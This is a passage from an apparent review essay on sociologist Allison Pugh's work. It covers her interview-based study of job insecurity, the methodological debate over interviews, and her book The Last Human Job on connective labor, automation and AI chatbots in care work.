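Pugh, however, was measuring whether people think they should have to worry about losing their jobs, which Salon's excerpt distinguishes from whether they do worry. Someone can feel safe this year and still believe that the company would owe them nothing if it let them go. The one-way honor system could therefore be widespread without any rise in insecurity. The book's larger claim, that a changing economy produced this attitude, is harder to support because it requires evidence that workers used to expect more, and interviews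 from one period cannot provide that.

### What an interview can show

The book relies almost entirely on interviews, and Pugh was defending that kind of evidence while she worked on the book. *What good are interviews for thinking about culture?* (Pugh, 2013) uses the same project to distinguish four kinds of information that interviews provide. The honorable is what people say to present themselves as admirable, such as Beth's account of her loyalty. The schematic is the view of the world that shows in their metaphors, jokes and turns of phrase. The visceral is what they feel strongly, whether or not it fits the rest of their story. Meta-feelings are feelings about feelings. When Clark said that he knew intellectually that lifelong jobs were gone but that his heart still expected one, he was describing both a feeling and his discomfort at having it.

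Martha says that losing her job was okay, but everything else she says suggests that it wasn't. A researcher can learn from this contradiction how she thinks she ought to feel, and how much work it takes her to feel that way, without having to decide which is true.

Pugh was arguing partly against the sociologist Stephen Vaisey, who in 2009 had applied a dual-process model to culture. In this model, people do most things through fast, automatic judgments and use slower, deliberate thought largely to explain themselves afterward. If so, an interviewer who asks for reasons may get a justification made up on the spot. Vaisey thought a multiple-choice question could do better, because people can recognize an answer that feels right even when they can't explain why. He used a survey question that asked teenagers how they would decide what to do if they were unsure what was right. Lamont and Swidler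 (2014), defending interviewing in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, describe the disagreement as being over whether people have a fairly unified set of values that one question might tap, or complex and contradictory motives that lead to different choices at different moments.

Vaisey's comment on Pugh's article is titled *Is interviewing compatible with the dual-process model of culture?* Lamont and Swidler list his 2009 paper among recent criticisms of interviewing, but cite his 2014 writing as a qualification. Pugh published a reply to him in 2014 and was still using the same method in her 2018 article.

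Other critics rejected both interviews and surveys as guides to behavior. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan (2014) called inferring what people do from what they say the "attitudinal fallacy." Their oldest example is from the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Hotels, restaurants and campgrounds refused them service once in 251 visits. Six months later, he asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. In a more recent study by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian, employers' survey answers implied that they would call back 61.7 percent of black applicants with a criminal record. When such men applied, the employers called back 14.7 percent. Jerolmack and Khan's criticism also applies to Vaisey, whose study relied on self-reports of behavior such as drinking and cheating at school.

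Vaisey's response, *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014), agreed with Pugh on this point. In *Interviews and Inference*, Tavory (2020) summarizes Vaisey's argument as being that talk predicts action imperfectly but fairly well. One review of the research puts the average correlation between attitudes and later behavior at 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is high for social science, but it still allows for many people who, like LaPiere's hotel owners, say one thing and do another.

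The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Jerolmack and Khan cite Pugh's article approvingly, and agree that interviews can reveal the "emotional landscape of desire, morality, and expectations" in which people live and that observers struggle to generalize beyond the people they watch. Lamont and Swidler concede that interviews give less accurate facts than observation, but argue that they make it much easier to compare different kinds of people systematically. This advantage matters for Pugh's book, whose best part is the contrast between firefighters and laid-off workers. No ethnographer could have watched 80 marriages and as many jobs.

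The one-way honor system is mainly a claim about what people think they owe and deserve, and interviews are a good way to study that. Even so, Pugh should worry about a bias Tavory describes, in which interviews push people to tell their lives as stories with themselves as the main character. Gary may have blamed himself partly because he spent two hours answering questions about himself. The format can't explain everything, though, because the stable workers had the same kind of interview and talked about mutual obligation.

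Her claims about how people behave need other evidence. To find out whether insecurity makes people work harder, organize less or leave their partners, researchers would have to follow the same people from before a layoff to well after it, and check their accounts against working hours, union votes and divorce records. Plant closings would be especially useful because everyone loses their job at once, whether or not they are good at compromise. Researchers could also test the dispute between Pugh and Vaisey by giving people both a long interview and a short survey, waiting a few years, and checking whether readers of the transcripts predict people's later behavior more accurately than the survey answers do.

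## From care work to AI: The Last Human Job

Pugh's third book grew out of her defense of interviewing. She began by studying care and teaching, and added AI later. In 2016 the ASA gave her $8,000 for her project "The Rationalization of Relational Labor", and she still spoke of "relational work" in 2017.

Among the talks on Pugh's curriculum vitae, "connective labor" first appears in the New School lecture of March 2018. The new term avoided confusion with "relational work", which economic sociologists already used. That term, from Viviana Zelizer, refers to the effort people put into matching payments to relationships, such as deciding whether money between friends is a gift or a loan.

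AI became central to the project that year. Pugh spoke about it at a Stanford symposium on medicine and at the ASA's annual meeting, and wrote an essay for *The New Yorker*, "Automated Health Care Offers Freedom from Shame, but Is It What Patients Need?" The National Science Foundation gave her $205,000 for 2018–2022 for a project titled "The Last Human Job?: Systematizing Connective Labor". In 2022, Princeton University Press still had the book under contract as *Seeing Each Other*, but published it in 2024 as *The Last Human Job*.

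Pugh also puts the work before the technology in her own explanations. In a *Q&A* with UVA Today just before the book's release, she said she wrote the book to name something people do every day, so that workers, employers and consumers could see it, value it and make room for it. In *An Inequality Of Being Seen*, her June 2020 essay for the magazine *Noema*, she pointed out that AI researchers had targeted teaching and therapy before the pandemic moved both online. She expected calls for nonhuman providers to grow afterward.

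### A hundred interviews and a robotics lab

Sources differ slightly on how many interviews Pugh conducted. She reported 106 in *Emotions and the Systematization of Connective Labor*, her 2021 article in *Theory, Culture & Society*. The ASA's prize citation for *The Last Human Job* gives 108, and the publisher's summary gives "over 110". All three give her observation time as either about 300 hours or hundreds of hours.

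Most of the people she interviewed were therapists, doctors and teachers. She also talked to chaplains, hairdressers, coaches and home caregivers, to some of the people they served, and to engineers and administrators who were trying to make the work more systematic. According to *Noema*'s author page, the research took her to therapy sessions in Virginia, juvenile detention classrooms in California and robots in Japan.

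Talking to the engineers was a good decision because it let Pugh hear the case for automation from people who believed it. Her study is weaker on the people receiving care. Her central claim is that a patient or student feels seen, but most of her evidence comes from the doctors and teachers, who may overestimate how well they do this and have a stake in the idea that no machine could do their job. The hours of observation help, though an observer can see a patient relax more easily than she can tell whether he felt understood.

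### What the work does, and what wears it down

The book begins with Erin Nash, an apprentice hospital chaplain. A patient, terrified and enraged at the prospect of a breathing tube, screams and clings to her hand as he calms himself. Later he thanks her for understanding his pain.

Pugh breaks this kind of work into three parts. The worker listens for what the other person feels, manages her own reactions so that they can go on, and reflects back what she has seen in them. Managing those reactions is emotional labor, but the other person also helps decide what the encounter means.

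Schools and clinics pay for a student to learn algebra or a patient to manage diabetes, not directly for connective labor, but Pugh says that connective labor is how those things get done. She told UVA Today that whenever she identified a benefit, it went both ways. Clients feel motivated, workers feel a sense of purpose, and both learn something about themselves. One of her interviewees was a postal worker in Texas whose customers threw her a going-away party, with cards that included their phone numbers so she could stay in touch.

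Pugh also makes a second, stronger claim that connection is valuable in itself, as a source of dignity for both people. Thomé (2025), in *The Irreducible Link*, a review for the French site *La Vie des idées*, explains that Pugh rejects the view of connection as "engine grease", useful only because it makes students attentive or patients compliant. The two claims need different evidence. If a machine taught algebra just as well, that would undermine the first claim but not the second.

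In the 2021 article, Pugh explains why she thought existing theories missed this. Some scholars treat emotion at work as a tool that systems can make more effective. Others treat it as a commodity that employers sell, with systems part of the job from the start. A third group sees it as something vulnerable that systems crush. Pugh found traces of all three in her interviews, but none accounted for how much meaning people found in the work. She called the larger pattern a "colliding intensification", in which employers create more of these jobs while pressing harder to measure and standardize them.

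Much of the damage the book describes happens without any AI. Pugh regards connective labor as a craft. Workers use their bodies as well as words, read other people's emotions, improvise, and recover from mistakes, sometimes with a good apology that brings the two people closer. A script leaves little room for this. Employers also tend to have the same workers collect data, so doctors and teachers spend time typing instead of connecting with patients and students. The typing takes even longer when a case doesn't fit the form.

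How bad this gets depends on what Pugh calls an organization's social architecture, or how it arranges people, time and money. Clinics and schools with a strong mission and few resources rely on heroes, many of whom burn out. One doctor said they wring themselves out like a sponge. Corporate providers treat connection as customer service and use technology to count and monitor it. Other professionals give each client as much time as the client needs, but only the affluent can afford them, and some lose their sense of purpose in this work.

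Pugh therefore predicts greater inequality, with organizations that serve the poor turning to apps while richer people keep paying for a person. Human attention takes time, which makes it expensive, and apps are cheap. These organizations are also the shortest of staff, so they have the most reason to use apps. Her interviews support this part of the prediction well, because access to good professionals' time is already very unequal. The part about richer people is a forecast that assumes they will go on preferring humans, which is plausible for therapists but less obvious for tutors, for example.

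Pugh thinks some organizations do this well without relying on heroic individuals. Their leaders and mentors treat connecting as a skill to teach, their shared culture values it, and their staff have enough time to do it. She told UVA Today that workers should point out to employers how each new reporting requirement harms relationships. This is sensible advice, but of limited help to workers whose bosses set their quotas.

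### The case for machines

Thomé reports that Pugh encountered three justifications for automating this work. The simplest is that a machine is better than nothing. Many people who need a therapist can't get one, or can't get one soon, while a chatbot is available at any hour for almost no money. It makes little difference to them that a good therapist would be better.

Pugh answers the "better than nothing" argument by saying that the "nothing" is a political choice. Governments and companies spend heavily on technology to make up for a shortage of human attention, when they could spend the money on people. A school district that buys a counseling app may also feel less pressure to hire a counselor. This is a good argument about budgets, but it doesn't show that a depressed person on a waiting list should avoid using a chatbot. It also depends on apps displacing human staff, and Pugh has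 more evidence that people use the "better than nothing" argument than that hiring falls as a result.

Another justification is that machines do some things better than people, above all because they don't judge. A patient may hide his drinking from a doctor but admit it to a screen. An experiment supports this. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people talk to an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was.

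Pugh takes shame seriously, describing how a poor Black patient facing a white doctor may be too ashamed to explain an illness and may then avoid doctors altogether. But in her view, human approval is valuable because the other person could have withheld it. A machine can't accept anyone because it can't judge anyone, so it is an improvement only over a bad professional.

I find this reply the most interesting of the three, but her own book makes it harder to rely on. She spends chapters showing how quotas and forms make capable doctors and teachers rushed and distracted. If so, many patients are choosing between a machine and a bad appointment, and the more convincing her account of standardization is, the better the machine looks.

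The last justification is that people and machines work better together, because software can take over the dull tasks and leave staff free for human contact. Pugh asks how the saved time will be used, since employers may simply add more patients to the schedule. Automation also creates work, because somebody has to turn each encounter into data. Pugh found that counseling app companies hired coaches to follow a script, but the coaches ended up improvising for the people using the app. The app concealed this connective labor, and the coaches got little reward for it.

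These examples show that freed time is often lost, though it doesn't have to be. Software that writes up a doctor's notes could remove the burden Pugh complains about. A clinic could test this by introducing the software in only some offices, keeping the number of appointments the same, and asking patients whether they felt heard.

### Seen by a human

Since the book came out, Pugh has focused more on chatbots in her public statements. On her Bluesky profile, she features a December 2024 *New York Times* opinion piece, "Human Interaction Is Now a Luxury Good", and says she is grateful for it. The paperback appeared in January 2026 with a new introduction and subtitle, *Seeing Each Other in an Age of Automation*. In a review for the IEEE's society for professional communication, Evans (2026) quotes Pugh as writing that Big Tech has "doubled down on the automation" of socio-emotional work.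 In the introduction, Pugh points to the millions of people who now have AI companions, and to companies offering chatbots for medical opinions, therapy and coaching. She links this reliance on technology to loneliness.

She had earlier described a "depersonalization crisis", in which people stay close to family and friends but lose their casual contacts in shops and civic life. Companies then offer "personalized" medicine or education with no person involved. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because loneliness may lead people to use chatbots as well as result from using them.

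In the new introduction, Pugh asks whether people need to be seen by a human being in particular. She had already conceded in *Noema* that computers can do the seeing. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on chatbots being clumsy, so their rapid improvement doesn't refute it.

Rubin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy*. Across nine studies, they gave 6,282 participants supportive replies written by AI but told some of them that a human had written the replies. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. Ratings fell if participants even suspected that the person had used AI to help. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, as Pugh would expect.

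This is good evidence that people value human attention for being human. However, the effect depended on believing that a person had written the reply, since every reply came from a machine. A company that passed off its chatbot as a person could produce the same effect, at least until its customers found out. The studies also measured reactions to written messages, which is very different from measuring the dignity Pugh describes between a chaplain and a patient.

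A clinical trial is harder to reconcile with her argument. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by an average of about six points on a 27-point scale in the chatbot group and by less than three on the waiting list. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

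Pugh says connective labor is how therapy achieves its goals, but people in the Therabot trial got better without a human therapist. The trial directly supports the "better than nothing" argument, because its comparison group got no treatment. It can't show that Therabot matches a therapist, since no group saw one, and staff monitored the conversations for safety. It also doesn't affect Pugh's point that workers gain purpose and self-knowledge from helping people and get neither when software takes over.

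Together, the two studies weaken her claim about results more than her claim about dignity. A trial that offered people a human therapist, a chatbot, or a chatbot they believed to be human would separate the two claims much better, but ethics boards would be reluctant to approve the deception.

### Prizes and critics

In 2025, *The Last Human Job* won two American Sociological Association (ASA) prizes, both called the Distinguished Scholarly Book Award. One came from the association itself (District of Columbia Sociological Society, *DMV Sociologists to Receive ASA Awards*, 2025), which gives it to the single best book of the two preceding calendar years (American Sociological Association, 2024). The other came from the ASA's section on labor and labor movements (American Sociological Association, *Labor and Labor Movements Award Recipient History*). Pugh had also won a best paper award from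 the section on communication, information technologies and media sociology for a 2022 article, "Constructing What Counts as Human at Work".

Nicole Aschoff reviewed the book in *Connective Labor After Braverman*, published in the socialist journal *Catalyst*. The title refers to Harry Braverman, who argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers break skilled work into simple steps to control it and pay less for it. Aschoff calls Pugh's position "bold and affirming" because Pugh describes a valuable human skill spreading to new occupations while most people expect technology to destroy skills. By contrast, Aschoff doubts that most workers have gained much from the skills that go into building apps and managing people with them.

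The magazine *Jacobin* ran the piece in September 2025 under a blunter title, *Capital Is Degrading Connective Labor*. Much of the book fits that headline, especially the chapters on corporate medicine. But Pugh also found exhausted workers in public clinics and schools that make no profit. Those places mainly need more staff, so taking profit out of care would not be enough to fix them.

Thomé admires the book but criticizes its treatment of gender. Pugh notes that people recognize connective labor more easily when women do it, but she doesn't examine whether women and men do it differently or for different ends. The gap is surprising because Pugh once chaired the ASA's sex and gender section. It also matters for her remedies, because if people think connecting comes naturally to women, naming it as a skill may not be enough to get workers paid for it.

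Thomé also complains that Pugh portrays connective labor extremely positively and mentions only in passing that it can serve selfish ends, as in politics or sales. A good car salesman can see his customer clearly, reflect back what he sees so that the customer feels understood, and use it to sell him a more expensive car. This fits Pugh's definition, which requires only that one person sees and the other feels seen. To exclude such cases, she would need a further condition about whose interests the seeing serves, and that condition would apply equally to a companion app that makes more money the longer a lonely person keeps talking.
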